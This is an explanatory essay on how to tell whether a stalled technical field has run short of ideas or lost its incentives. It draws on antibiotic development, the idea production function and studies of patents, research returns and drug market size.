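# Why a technical field stalls: telling a shortage of ideas from a collapse of incentives

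## What it means for a field to stall

A technical field stalls when it produces its usual kind of results more slowly and the slowdown lasts more than a year or two. Economists and researchers have argued for decades over why this happens. Some think the field runs short of ideas that can be found, others think the people who pay for research lose their reason to pay, and others blame regulators, buyers or the lack of something the work needs. People now have much the same argument over claims that progress in artificial intelligence is slowing.

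Antibiotics are the standard example. Pharmacologists sort them into classes, groups of drugs that share a mechanism, so two slight variations on penicillin count only once. Stennett, Back and Race (2022), in *Derivation of a Precise and Consistent Timeline for Antibiotic Development*, dated the discovery of the 38 classes that doctors use. Researchers found 24 of them from 1943 to 1962, but only two in 1987 and one more since, in 2005. Many accounts ignore the 2005 discovery and describe a "discovery void" since 1987, a date that Stennett and colleagues want revised. Silver (2022), in *Recent advances and challenges in antibacterial drug development*, puts the last successful discovery in 1984. Whichever date is right, researchers once found more than one class a year and have found almost none for decades.

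People who know antibiotic development well disagree about why it has stalled. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who has searched for antibiotics, wrote in *Chemistry World* that the limiting factor is probably the biology of bacteria rather than the money to be made. Matt Burnett, in *Antibiotics Are an Economic Failure*, blames medical practice and the market. His main example is the start-up Achaogen, which took about $500 million of public and private funding, won approval for a new antibiotic, sold $800,000 worth of it in six months and filed for bankruptcy within a year of the launch. Both may have their facts right, since bacteria can be hard to kill and hospitals can be poor customers at the same time, but neither fact shows which problem is holding the field back.

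### Four causes and a false alarm

*Idea depletion* means that each further result takes more research effort because researchers have already found the easier ones. Lowe's account partly fits this description. He kept accidentally making compounds that killed mammalian cells, whereas killing wild bacteria with their defenses intact was "a major event", and chemists have already tried and failed with many of the obvious bacterial targets. But a field can be hard from the start, so showing depletion also requires evidence that the work used to be easier.

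In an *incentive collapse*, research effort falls because the expected reward to those who fund it has fallen. The reward for developing antibiotics is weak. According to *Understanding Markets for Antimicrobial Drugs* (2023), from the US health department's planning office (ASPE), the median new antimicrobial cost about $1.5 billion to develop and sold $28 million in its first nine quarters. The median cancer drug cost about $3.1 billion and sold $272 million, nearly five times as much per dollar of development cost. Here too, a low level alone does not show a collapse. One also has to show that the reward was once better, or that rival uses of the money have come to pay better.

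*Institutional obstruction* occurs when rules, buyers, funders or lost organisations hold back a field that still has ideas and demand. American hospitals usually receive a fixed payment for each diagnosis, whichever antibiotic they give, so a hospital that chooses an expensive new drug over a cheap old one pays the difference itself. ASPE cites sales data showing that hospitals used colistin, an old generic with toxic side effects, more often than newer, more effective drugs.

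The remaining cause is an *input shortage*, in which a lack of something other than ideas, such as computer chips, data or trial patients, limits research. For example, a company testing a drug against resistant infections may find very few suitable patients at any one hospital, no matter how good its drug is or how large its budget.

These causes overlap. The hospital payment rule, for example, is an obstruction that weakens incentives by lowering sales. Asking what would have to change is a practical way to sort such cases. If a new payment rule would make the drug worth developing, the rule was the obstacle. If the drug would sell too little under any sensible rule, because doctors rightly keep it in reserve, the problem is paying by the dose at all.

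Sometimes a field appears to stall only because of how its progress is measured. Clancy gives an example in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review of the economic evidence. Between 1980 and 2008, American agricultural research effort stayed roughly constant, and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, from roughly 100 bushels to roughly 150. Progress was steady when measured in bushels, but the same gains expressed as a growth rate slowed from 1.5 percent a year to 1.0 percent.

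Economists mostly prefer the percentage, because their growth models need technology to improve by a steady proportion. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), the best-known study in this tradition, defines an idea as a proportional improvement. It acknowledges that this definition is a convenience, and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

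Whether a field appears to have stalled can depend on what is counted. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) found that American firms obtain more patents per unit of research input than they used to, while the growth of the average firm, after allowing for its patents, has declined. This looks like a stall only when measured by growth. Similarly, ASPE reports that patents on antibacterial compounds rose over about a decade, while approvals of new antibacterial drugs had been declining since at least the 1980s. One reason to trust approvals more is that a patent may cover a compound that never treats anyone.

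The delay between discovery and approval also distorts counts of new antibiotic classes. GSK's chemists discovered the antibiotic gepotidacin in 2007, as Burnett relates, but the FDA, the American drug regulator, did not approve it until March 2025. GSK's *Blujepa (gepotidacin) approved by US FDA* (2025) describes it as the first of a new class of oral antibiotics for simple urinary infections in nearly 30 years. A list of classes in use drawn up in 2022 could not include it, so the most recent years on any such list look emptier than they were. Counting by date of approval instead can credit recent years with older work, since, as Slate Star Codex's *Some Antibiotic Stagnation* (2014) points out, a drug approved in 2010 might be the product of 1980s science. For antibiotics, though, the correction is small, because a few late additions still leave the years since 1987 far short of the 24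 classes of 1943 to 1962.

### The accounting identity

Once an observer has settled what to count, a simple identity splits any change in results into two parts:

results = research effort × research productivity

Research effort is the people, money and equipment that go into research, adjusted for their price. Research productivity is the number of results per unit of effort. Clancy shows why the price adjustment matters with an example in which an industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000 a year, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. Both salaries are already corrected for general inflation. Spending quadruples, but effort stays the same because either budget would hire 1,000 scientists.

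For changes over time, the product becomes a sum:

growth rate of results = growth rate of effort + growth rate of productivity

Bloom and colleagues applied this to the whole American economy. They measured results as the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain, a common proxy for technological progress. Since the 1930s, research effort had risen 23-fold, or 4.3 percent a year, while research productivity had fallen 41-fold, or 5.1 percent a year. Together, these rates mean that progress slowed by 0.8 percent a year, which over some seven decades left it at a little over half its old pace.

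Now take an imaginary field in which 1,000 researchers produce ten results a year, and let its output halve in two different ways.

| | Researchers | Results per 100 researchers per year | Results per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 1 | 10 |
| Effort halves | 500 | 1 | 5 |
| Productivity halves | 1,000 | 0.5 | 5 |

If the fall takes ten years, results shrink by about 7 percent a year in both cases, so the two look identical to anyone who counts only results. They differ in the cost per result. Suppose a researcher costs $200,000 a year, including equipment, and each result costs $20 million at the start. A result still costs $20 million after effort has halved, but $40 million after productivity has halved.

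Falling productivity need not cause a stall. If the field had doubled its staff while productivity halved, it would still produce ten results a year. Something like this happened with computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but Bloom and colleagues estimate that each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Ideas became harder to find for decades, and the industry kept its pace by hiring more researchers.

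The identity describes a stall without explaining it. Economists don't observe research productivity directly but calculate it by dividing results by effort. Anything that raises effort without raising results therefore lowers measured productivity, whether because discoveries have become harder to make or because two laboratories are doing the same work. Bloom and colleagues say that a factor of 23 in their 41-fold fall follows from the calculation itself, because effort rose by that much.

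Each factor can also lower the other. Heavy effort uses up the easier ideas sooner, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity in semiconductors may have fallen so fast because the industry expanded its research so much. Cutting effort can also do damage. ASPE warns that when a bankrupt company disbands its antibiotic team, its expertise may be lost, and whoever takes up the problem later has to relearn it. The field has lost many people. CIDRAP's *Report warns of 'brain drain' from antibiotic research and development* gives an industry body's count of authors on papers about antimicrobial resistance, which fell from 3,599 in 1995 to 1,827 some two decades or more later.

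Falling productivity can also reduce effort. If the expected cost of developing a successful drug rises from $1 billion to $2 billion, a company may well drop the project even though the drug would sell as well as before. The retreat of large drug companies from antibiotics is therefore weaker evidence for the market explanation than it looks. Silver dates the start of that retreat to the beginning of this century and adds that discovery research had been unproductive, quite apart from financial and regulatory problems.

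The imaginary field shows how misleading the bookkeeping can be. In one history, its ideas run down and productivity halves. Because each result now costs twice as much, the sponsors dismiss half the researchers, and results fall from ten a year to 2.5. In a second history, the sponsors lose their market and dismiss half the researchers first. The best people scatter, the productivity of those who stay halves, and results again fall to 2.5. Under the identity, half of the decline in both histories counts as lost effort and half as lost productivity, even though depletion set off the whole decline in the first and the loss of the market did in the second. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to know whether effort or productivity fell first, and why.

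### Private and social value

A company is motivated by its *prize*, the private return it expects from a successful result. The prize can differ greatly from the result's value to everyone else.

Suppose a company develops a drug that cures infections resistant to every other antibiotic. Doctors rightly reserve it for desperate cases, because heavy use would breed resistance to it, so the company sells only a few thousand courses. Every patient who has a hip replaced or undergoes chemotherapy is somewhat safer because the drug exists, but none of them pays for that safety. ASPE's *Analytical Framework for Examining the Value of Antibacterial Products* estimates the private return and social value of drugs against six kinds of infection. The average private return ranged from a loss of $4.5 million, for pneumonia caught in hospital, to a gain of $37.4 million, for pneumonia caught outside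 it. The lowest social value of the six was $486.6 million, more than ten times the highest private return.

The reward for progress in a field can be small because society has little to gain from it. Once people had cars, a faster carriage horse was worth less to both its breeder and the public, so nobody had reason to rescue the breeding of carriage horses. A discovery's value to society also does not make it easier to find. The figures for antibiotics show that society would gain from more of them, but do not show whether chemists could find them.

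### What hangs on the diagnosis

The practical question is usually whether new money would restart the field. In the imaginary field whose effort had halved, restoring the old budget of $200 million brings back ten results a year, if the experts are still available to hire. In the one whose productivity had halved, ten results a year now take $400 million, and even that will soon be too little if ideas keep getting scarcer. If a rule blocks the work, more money may not help until somebody changes the rule. If trial patients or chips are scarce, rival teams may spend the new money bidding against each other for the same supply.

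Antibiotics have already had a trial of this kind. Burnett puts public and philanthropic spending on antibiotic research at $1.5 to 2 billion a year, with a similar sum from private sources, and notes that the number of drugs in development stayed in the low 40s from 2014 to 2021. Peseckytė reported in *Number of drug candidates to fight superbugs shrinks significantly* (2026) that the pipeline of promising medicines against resistant infections had shrunk by more than a third in five years. These figures fit both Lowe's explanation and Burnett's. If Lowe is right, the pipeline did not grow because money does not solve the problem. Burnett argues that most of the help was *push* money, which pays for research in advance, and that companies lack *pull* money, which rewards a finished drug.

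Whether a great deal of public money is well spent depends on which explanation is right. Towse and Silverman Bonnifield (2022), in *An Ambitious USG Advanced Commitment for Subscription-Based Purchasing of Novel Antimicrobials*, estimate that a US programme of guaranteed payments for new antimicrobials would return $28 in benefits for every dollar over 30 years. That return depends on the payments leading to new drugs. If biology is the limit, fewer drugs will come, though a government that pays only on delivery will lose less than one that paid for the research beforehand.

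A forecaster also needs the diagnosis, because the same falling curve can continue in different ways. Under depletion, it is reasonable to expect a continued slow decline unless effort keeps growing, and a lasting recovery only if somebody opens up a new place to look. A field held back by a rule can revive soon after the rule is removed, with no warning in its past output. An input shortage eases as fast as suppliers can add to the stock. After an incentive collapse, restoring the reward revives the field only after the time development takes, which for gepotidacin was 18 years from discovery to market. If a government raised the reward for antibiotics today and counted approvals five years later, it could easily and wrongly conclude that biology had been the obstacle, because the new drugs would still be in trials.

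## How a field runs short of ideas

Researchers tend to start with the projects that look cheapest and most likely to work. If a laboratory has a list of 100 possible experiments, and its staff can judge at all well which are quick and promising, they will run those first. After ten years, most of the experiments left will be slow, expensive and unlikely to work. Each new result will then cost more than the early ones did, even though nobody has become worse at research. If the staff had picked experiments at random, the cost per result would have stayed about the same until the list ran out.

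Crowding also lowers productivity. When two teams race to make the same compound, the field does the work twice for one compound. This damage is reversible, unlike depletion, which is permanent because a field can make its easy discoveries only once. If a crowded field halves its staff, it removes much of the duplicated work, and each remaining researcher produces more.

Newcomers also have more to learn than their predecessors did. An engineer who wants to improve a jet engine must first master much of what earlier engineers worked out. *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2005) models this problem. Innovators can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, but either choice leaves each of them able to do less alone, so they come to depend on teams. Jones found support for all six of the model's predictions in data on individual inventors. For example,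 inventors have been getting older when they first patent, and research teams have been getting larger.

It is harder to say how much this burden slows a field. An inventor who starts at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses five of 40 working years, or an eighth. Unless those are the most productive years, longer study can't explain a several-fold fall in productivity, and most of the fall would have to come from narrower expertise and the difficulty of coordinating specialists. Fort and colleagues note that Jones uses a model to link older inventors and bigger teams to slower growth, but doesn't show the link in output data.

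### The idea production function

Economists put these mechanisms into one equation, the idea production function:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level a technology has reached, such as transistors per chip or bushels of corn per acre. Its growth rate is a percentage per year.
- S is research effort.
- λ (lambda) captures duplication. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.75, doubling them raises it by only 68 percent, because 2^0.75 is about 1.68.
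- β (beta) captures depletion. If β is 0, past progress makes no difference, and a constant staff produces constant percentage growth forever, as the economist Paul Romer assumed in an influential model of 1990. If β is above 0, each advance makes the next percentage gain harder. The burden of knowledge belongs here, since it grows with what people already know.
- α (alpha) covers everything else that affects the yield of research, including its tools and organisation.

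Growth stays constant only if S^λ rises as fast as A^β, which gives a simple rule:

growth rate of effort = β × growth rate of A ÷ λ

Suppose β is 3, a little below the 3.4 that Bloom and colleagues estimate for the American economy, and technology improves by 1.5 percent a year. Technology then doubles in about 47 years. Over that time A^β rises by a factor of 2³, or eight, so the country needs eight times its original research effort to keep improving at the same rate. Without duplication, effort has to grow by about 4.5 percent a year. With a λ of 0.75, it has to grow by about 6 percent a year and end up 16 times as large.

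If the country freezes its research effort instead, growth falls from 1.5 percent to half that in about 22 years and to just under 0.5 percent after 50, but never reaches zero. Depletion alone should therefore slow a field gradually, over decades. A field that stops within a few years probably has some other problem as well.

### Measuring the decline

Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing research spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, a proxy for researchers' pay. This also roughly accounts for talent, because less able researchers usually earn less and so count for less.

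Research effort behind Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors per chip, rose 18-fold, based on the combined research of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers around the world. Yet chip density kept growing at about 35 percent a year. If research productivity had stayed constant, 18 times the effort should have raised that rate to more than 600 percent.

The factor of 18 depends on which research is counted, but every version shows a large fall in productivity. When Bloom and colleagues counted only the part of each firm's research that matched its share of semiconductor patents, research effort rose 8-fold. A broader count gave a 26-fold rise. Counting Intel's spending alone would give a 347-fold rise, but Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects one company's growth.

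Other fields gave less uniform results.

| Field | Years | Rise in effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | fell 18-fold |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | fell 52-fold |
| Corn yields, with pest and weed control | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | fell 12-fold |
| Cotton yields, with pest and weed control | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | rose 1.7-fold |
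| Cancer deaths, all publications | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | fell 1.2-fold |
| Cancer deaths, clinical trials only | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | fell 4.8-fold |
| Heart disease deaths, clinical trials only | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | fell 25-fold |

In medicine, Bloom and colleagues lacked good data on spending by disease, so they measured effort by the number of published papers and results by the years of life saved by falling death rates. In 1985, each published cancer trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one. The size of the decline depends heavily on which papers are counted. From 1975 to 2006, productivity fell 4.8-fold per trial but only 1.2-fold per cancer paper of any kind. Paper counts are also a doubtful measure of effort, since researchers can split the same work into more papers. Cancer research became more productive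 between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so a field may get easier before it gets harder. New drug approvals per unit of effort also fell.

Duplication probably accounts for a small part of these declines. With a λ of 0.75, duplication from an 18-fold rise in effort would cut productivity by a factor of about two, leaving depletion to explain a factor of about nine. Economists disagree about the value of λ. Bloom and colleagues mostly set it to 1, partly because they expect less duplication when a field grows gradually than when it doubles in a year.

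The speed at which research productivity falls is a poor guide to how depleted a field is. It fell faster in chip research than in the economy as a whole, about 6.8 percent a year against 5.3, yet Bloom and colleagues give chips a β of only 0.2 because chips improved so much. Research productivity fell by about 7 percent for every 35 percent gain in chip density, whereas in the economy it fell by about 5 percent for every 1.5 percent of growth. The comparison depends on the units, though. If a chip needs four times the transistors to be twice as useful, its growth rate is halved and its β rises to 0.4.

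### Is steady percentage growth a fair standard?

All these estimates treat constant percentage growth as normal and count any difficulty in sustaining it as a decline. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the study, asks why that should be the benchmark. In the equation, when β is 1, each researcher adds the same absolute amount every year, and only the percentage shrinks. When β is between 0 and 1, each researcher adds *more* than earlier researchers did, yet this still counts as ideas getting harder to find.

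Chips are an extreme case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, an increase of about three million times. Effort rose 18-fold, so by the end each unit of effort was adding more than 100,000 times as many transistors. It would be strange to say the people doing this work were running out of ideas.

Bloom and colleagues used percentages because they wanted to test a large family of growth models in which a permanent research subsidy permanently raises the growth rate. Those models require a constant number of researchers to produce constant percentage growth, and the evidence against that assumption is strong. But percentages don't suit every field. American life expectancy has risen by a fairly steady 1.8 years per decade since 1950, so they measured medical progress in years gained.

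A β above 1 is a more sensible warning sign that a field is stalling, because it means that each researcher adds less even in absolute terms. Chips are well below 1, but corn is less clear. The figures in Clancy's review, with constant effort and a constant gain of 1.5 bushels a year, imply a β of about 1. Bloom and colleagues get between 4.5 and 7.2, largely because they count research aimed at corn yields, which grew several-fold, while Clancy's figure covers all agricultural research, which hardly grew. Both ways of counting effort are reasonable, but they lead to very different estimates of how depleted corn breeding is.

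### Evidence that ideas are as easy to find as ever

Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth rather than observing them directly. Two studies that the US Census Bureau first issued as working papers in 2025 examine this inference using the bureau's confidential business records. Both conclude that ideas are not getting harder to find.

Fort and colleagues (revised 2026) matched American patents to a record of nearly all private employers from 1977 to 2021. They found that patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. The ratio fell among publicly listed companies, whose share of patents shrank from 63 to 55 percent. Earlier researchers often had data only on listed companies, which may be why they saw a decline.

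Fort and colleagues also followed individual firms over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10 percent obtained about 2.5 percent more patents. By the 2010s, the same increase came with about 4.6 percent more. The estimates don't prove that the spending caused the patents, but a hidden cause could produce this trend only if it had grown stronger over the four decades.

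Evidence from Fort and colleagues suggests that patents have not become more trivial. They looked at "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones. Breakthroughs per research dollar surged around the time of the personal computer and the early internet, then fell, but finished above their starting level. The link between patents and business growth also persisted. When a firm's stock of patents grew by an extra 10 percentage points over five years, its sales per worker grew by an extra 1.2 points at the start of the study period and 3.7 at the end. If firms had been padding their portfolios with worthless patents, that link should have weakened.

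The growth that firms shared regardless of their own patents did decline. The magazine Asterisk concludes that ideas may have become harder to sell, and gives the example of plant breeders who keep producing better seeds that farmers don't buy. Yields would stagnate, and the method of Bloom and colleagues would attribute the stagnation to the breeders.

This objection is serious, but it doesn't rule out depletion. Fort and colleagues suggest that part of the missing growth may reflect weaker spillovers, meaning that firms benefit less from one another's ideas. Large firms may have become better at keeping rivals away from their inventions. Or the inventions themselves may have become narrower and less useful to others, which would be a form of depletion. Fort and colleagues also acknowledge that many ideas are never patented and that those might be the ones growing scarce. Their results make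 it hard to believe that American firms have become worse at inventing patentable things, but provide less evidence about how much those inventions are worth to the rest of the economy.

The other study, *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025), uses data on manufacturers from 1976 to 2018. It estimates that the return on an extra dollar of accumulated research has roughly doubled since the 1970s. This is puzzling, because firms should respond by doing more research until the return falls back to its cost. The cost must therefore have risen. That cost depends on interest rates, the after-tax price of research, and *obsolescence*, the rate at which old research loses its commercial value. The first two fell, so Ando and colleagues conclude that obsolescence rose.

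In a hypothetical case where borrowing costs 5 percent a year and research loses 10 percent of its value each year, a firm needs a 15 percent return to break even. If firms now earn 30 percent but still choose not to expand, and their borrowing costs haven't risen, their research must be losing about 25 percent of its value a year. A firm that spends $100 million a year on research can maintain a stock worth $1 billion when it loses 10 percent a year, but only $400 million when it loses 25 percent. So the return on additional research can rise while research still adds little to growth, because so much of the spending replaces lost value.

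Ando and colleagues provide independent support for the argument by elimination by measuring how firms respond to rivals. They find that firms reduce their research when rivals increase theirs, and they infer that this rivalry has intensified sharply since 1990. VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program launched in 1979, shows how a leading product can lose its position to rivals. It soon had more than 18 competitors, and Lotus took the lead after 1983.

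The same example shows a weakness in the case against depletion. Lotus took most of the market with a spreadsheet that benefited users only to the extent that it was better than its rival. Ando and colleagues measure output by inflation-adjusted revenue, so a firm can show high returns by taking customers from a competitor, even if everyone else benefits little.

Ando and colleagues also ask why managers haven't noticed, if productivity inside firms is really falling by 8 to 10 percent a year. One would expect managers to cut research spending, but it has grown. A possible explanation comes from the chip industry, where Bloom and colleagues argue that demand for better chips grew so quickly that firms were willing to pay ever more for each improvement. Rewards can also change productivity directly, for instance when established firms turn to research that mainly protects their market position.

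### One field and the whole economy

A field can use up its ideas while new ones keep appearing elsewhere in the economy. Engineers may have had few ways left to improve the steam engine by the time others were working on electric motors and, later, semiconductors. If progress works this way, anyone who studies fields one at a time will find depletion everywhere, even if the economy as a whole is not running short of ideas.

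Bloom and colleagues respond that, by their estimate, research productivity across the whole American economy fell 41-fold, which should not have happened if new fields had fully made up for the exhaustion of old ones. They acknowledge that opening a field could still be as easy as it was in the 1930s if all the additional research went into improving existing products. They think this unlikely, since it's hard to see why none of the additional researchers would have worked on opening new fields. The estimate for the whole economy is also the one most vulnerable to the seed problem, because regulation, competition and much else affect national growth.

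Movement between fields makes it harder to tell why any one of them has stalled. Fort and colleagues report that manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 percent in the 1970s to 12 percent in the 2010s, while the share from firms in information, management and professional services rose to 66 percent. Some of this shift may be reclassification, since companies that once made goods now design them and leave production to others. But talented people also go where the prospects are best. A field can lose them because it is running short of ideas or because a neighbouring field has become more exciting, and in the second case its remaining ideas may be as good as ever.

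### When "the low-hanging fruit is gone" means something

People often explain a stall by saying that the low-hanging fruit is gone. Testing this explanation requires a measure of how easy a discovery was that doesn't depend on when it was made. If "low-hanging" just means "found early", the explanation is empty, because whatever was discovered first counts as easy by definition and the explanation fits every field that has ever slowed down.

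Botanists cataloguing an island's plants can tell whether new species have become harder to find, because they can count how many specimens of each species grow per hectare. If earlier botanists listed the common species and the recent additions are all rare, the search has become harder. But if the recent additions are as common as the early ones, something else is slowing the catalogue, perhaps a shortage of botanists. The nearest equivalent in a laboratory is the number of candidates researchers must test for each success while their method stays the same.

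The β in the idea production function doesn't meet this standard. Bloom and colleagues calculate it from growth and effort, so it includes the effect of anything else that slows growth. Fort and colleagues object that one can always fit the data perfectly by choosing a different β for each period or sector. Jones's evidence is better in this respect, because anyone can record inventors' ages and team sizes without knowing how fast the economy grew. Those trends could still have other causes, such as employers demanding more degrees.

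Ease also depends on the tools and concepts available. A drone that can photograph cliffs makes some of the island's hardest plants easy to find. A new theory can even make old learning unnecessary, as the essay *Against the burden of knowledge* argues from the history of astronomy. Astronomers who used Ptolemy's earth-centred model had to master an elaborate system of epicycles, small circles riding on larger ones. This burden lifted more slowly than the essay claims when it says the burden vanished "in an instant" with Copernicus. He kept epicycles in his 1543 model, and Kepler published elliptical orbits only in 1609. But later astronomers could improve on Kepler without learning Ptolemy's methods.

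A better tool raises α in the equation, but its benefit wears off. Suppose a new instrument doubles a field's growth from 1.5 to 3 percent a year, with a β of 3 and a fixed staff. Researchers then use up the accessible ideas faster, and growth falls back to 1.5 percent after about 11 years. The burst of breakthrough patents around the personal computer and the internet followed roughly this pattern. So did the productivity of cancer research, which rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, though Bloom and colleagues don't identify a tool that caused the rise.

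## How rewards change the amount and yield of research

The idea production function takes research effort as given. In practice, the size of the reward affects how much research companies and governments fund and which projects they choose. A change in the reward can therefore change research productivity even when the supply of ideas stays the same.

### The investment rule

A company that wants to make money should fund a project if

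probability of success × prize > cost

Suppose a project costs $10 million, has a 30 percent chance of success and would earn the company $60 million if it worked. The expected return is $18 million, so the project is worth funding.

Most prizes arrive years after the spending, and the company has to discount them for the wait:

probability of success × prize ÷ (1 + r)^t > cost

Here r is the annual return the company could earn elsewhere, and t is the number of years until the prize arrives. If r is 10 percent and the wait is ten years, a prize of $60 million is worth about $23 million today. The expected return drops to about $7 million, so the company should turn the project down, even though the project's chance of success and eventual earnings haven't changed.

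In a hypothetical field, five possible projects each cost 10 and succeed with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The prize arrives immediately, to keep the sums simple. If the prize is 60, the expected returns are 30, 18, 12, 6 and 3, so investors fund the first three projects. The table shows what happens when the prize or the probabilities change. "Yield" is the average number of successes per funded project, which is the same as research productivity here because every project costs the same.

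| | Projects funded | Total spending | Expected successes | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize of 60 | 3 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Prize falls to 25 | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| All probabilities halve, prize stays at 60 | 1 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Prize rises to 250 | 5 | 50 | 1.15 | 0.23 |

When the prize falls to 25, investors keep only their best project, so effort falls by two thirds and yield rises. Halving the probabilities cuts effort by the same amount but lowers yield, so the two declines look identical in the spending figures.

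The last row shows that productivity can fall without a shortage of ideas. Investors fund any project whose cost per expected success is below the prize, so a larger prize leads them to accept worse odds. At a prize of 250, even the project with a 5 percent chance is worth trying, so they fund all five. The field produces more successes than before, but yield falls to 0.23, lower than when the ideas got worse.

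Higher costs can also look like depletion. If the cost of each project rose to 20 while the prize stayed at 60, investors would fund only the first project and would spend 40 per expected success. They would spend the same amount per expected success if every project's probability of success had halved instead. A regulator who demands trials twice as large could therefore produce the same cost figures as a shortage of good ideas.

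### When the example breaks down

Yield rises after a cut in the prize only if investors can rank their projects. Suppose they know that the five projects succeed 23 percent of the time on average but can't tell which are more likely to succeed. Each project then has an expected return of 13.8 at a prize of 60, so they fund all five, but only 5.75 at a prize of 25, so they fund none. Yield stays at 0.23 until the prize falls below about 43, when they stop funding research altogether. Real investors know more than the average success rate but less than the table assumes, so a smaller prize should raise yield by less than the table shows.

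The example also assumes that people who leave take no essential knowledge with them. If the one team remaining at a prize of 25 depended on departed colleagues, its chance of success might drop from 0.5 to 0.25, the same yield that depletion produced. A sponsor who noticed would close the project, since its expected return would be only 6.25.

Governments and charities may fund research without expecting a private return, so in a field that depends on them, that return can shrink for years before research effort falls.

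### Measuring rewards and ideas together

For decades, American inventors applied for roughly the same number of patents each year while companies spent more and more on research. Kortum (1993) studied this relationship in *Equilibrium R&D and the patent-R&D ratio*, using American data from 1957 to 1989. Patents per research dollar fell, perhaps because inventors were running out of good opportunities. Or markets may have grown, making each invention worth more and drawing companies into less promising projects, as in the last row of the table. Companies may also have patented a smaller share of their inventions, in which case inventions per dollar may not have fallen.

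Depletion alone doesn't easily explain this history. In the five-project example, worse odds lead investors to spend less, but American companies spent more. Unless someone else was paying for the research, the rewards had probably grown too. The decline also depends on the data used, since Fort and colleagues found the opposite trend from 1977 on.

Ideally, a study would measure the reward for research and the state of the ideas separately. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, did this with American patents on energy-saving technology from 1970 to 1994. Popp used energy prices to measure the reward, because a more efficient furnace is worth more when fuel is expensive. He used later patents' citations of earlier ones to measure how useful existing knowledge was to inventors. If later inventors keep citing the patents of a certain year, those patents probably gave them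 something to build on.

Popp found that both higher energy prices and better existing knowledge led to more energy-saving patents, and that leaving out the quality of knowledge distorted the estimates. For example, suppose oil prices double and inventors respond strongly but use up the best ideas, so patenting falls five years later while oil is still expensive. An economist who looked only at prices would wrongly conclude that they hardly affect inventors.

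A follow-up, *They Don't Invent Them Like They Used To*, found diminishing returns to energy research both over time and within a single year. The decline over time is consistent with depletion, while the decline within a year suggests duplicated work or weaker projects. Citations are an imperfect guide, though, because a good patent in an unfashionable field may have few later inventors to cite it.

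Higher rewards can also change the kind of progress a field makes. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, describe research by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins on air conditioners sold by the American department store Sears. Between 1960 and 1980, the typical model became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. In the next decade, after energy prices had risen, efficiency improved a great deal and costs barely changed. Anyone who measured progress only by cost would have seen a stall in the 1980s.

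### How strongly drug research responds

Economists have often used drug companies' records to study the effect of rewards, because the companies keep good data on their products and sales. The main difficulty is separating cause from effect, since a large market attracts new drugs and a good new drug also creates a large market.

Acemoglu and Linn got around this problem by using changes in the age of the American population. As the baby boomers grew older, the market shrank for drugs that young people use and grew for drugs that middle-aged people use. Drug research did not cause these shifts in age, so any matching change in the number of new drugs probably came from the change in demand. When the potential market for a category of drugs grew by 1 percent, approvals of new non-generic drugs in that category rose by about 4 percent. Approvals of drugs with active ingredients new to the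 American market, a stricter measure of innovation, rose by 4 to 6 percent.

These effects are smaller when measured against actual sales instead of potential market size. Potential market size is based on the number of people in each age group and their incomes, and it holds each group's drug use fixed. Acemoglu and Linn report that a 1 percent rise in potential market size went with a rise of about 4 percent in actual sales, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to sales. They also note that the extra drugs might be less useful than the earlier ones, which would make the gain for patients smaller.

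Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found a much weaker response. They used sales from 14 countries between 1997 and 2007 and counted only drugs with a new active ingredient. To isolate demand, they used market sizes predicted from population, deaths from the relevant diseases and national income. Averaged across types of drug, a 1 percent larger market led to 0.23 percent more new drugs. The figure was 0.10 percent when they assumed the same response for every type.

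The size of the response determines how much of a stall a shrinking market can explain. Halving the market eventually halves the number of new drugs if the response is proportional, but reduces it by only about 15 percent under the 0.23 estimate. Neither figure reliably predicts what happens when a market nearly disappears, because at some point even the best project is no longer worth its cost. In the five-project example, that happens when the prize falls below 20.

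By the same 0.23 estimate, doubling a market adds only about 17 percent to the number of new drugs, so revenue per new drug rises by about 70 percent. If companies increase their research spending in line with revenue, spending per new drug rises by the same proportion. A growing market could therefore make drug research look much less productive even if the ideas available when the growth began were as good as before.

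Dubois and colleagues calculate that one more new drug requires about $2.5 billion of extra revenue over its lifetime, in 2007 dollars and discounted for delay. They consider this plausible because development cost about $800 million to $1 billion per drug at the time, and making and selling a drug took about half of revenue. But they can't say why extra revenue produces so few new drugs. The cause could be depletion, with the easier drugs already on the market, but it could also be that competing drugs push prices down, rival companies duplicate each other's research, or trials become more expensive.

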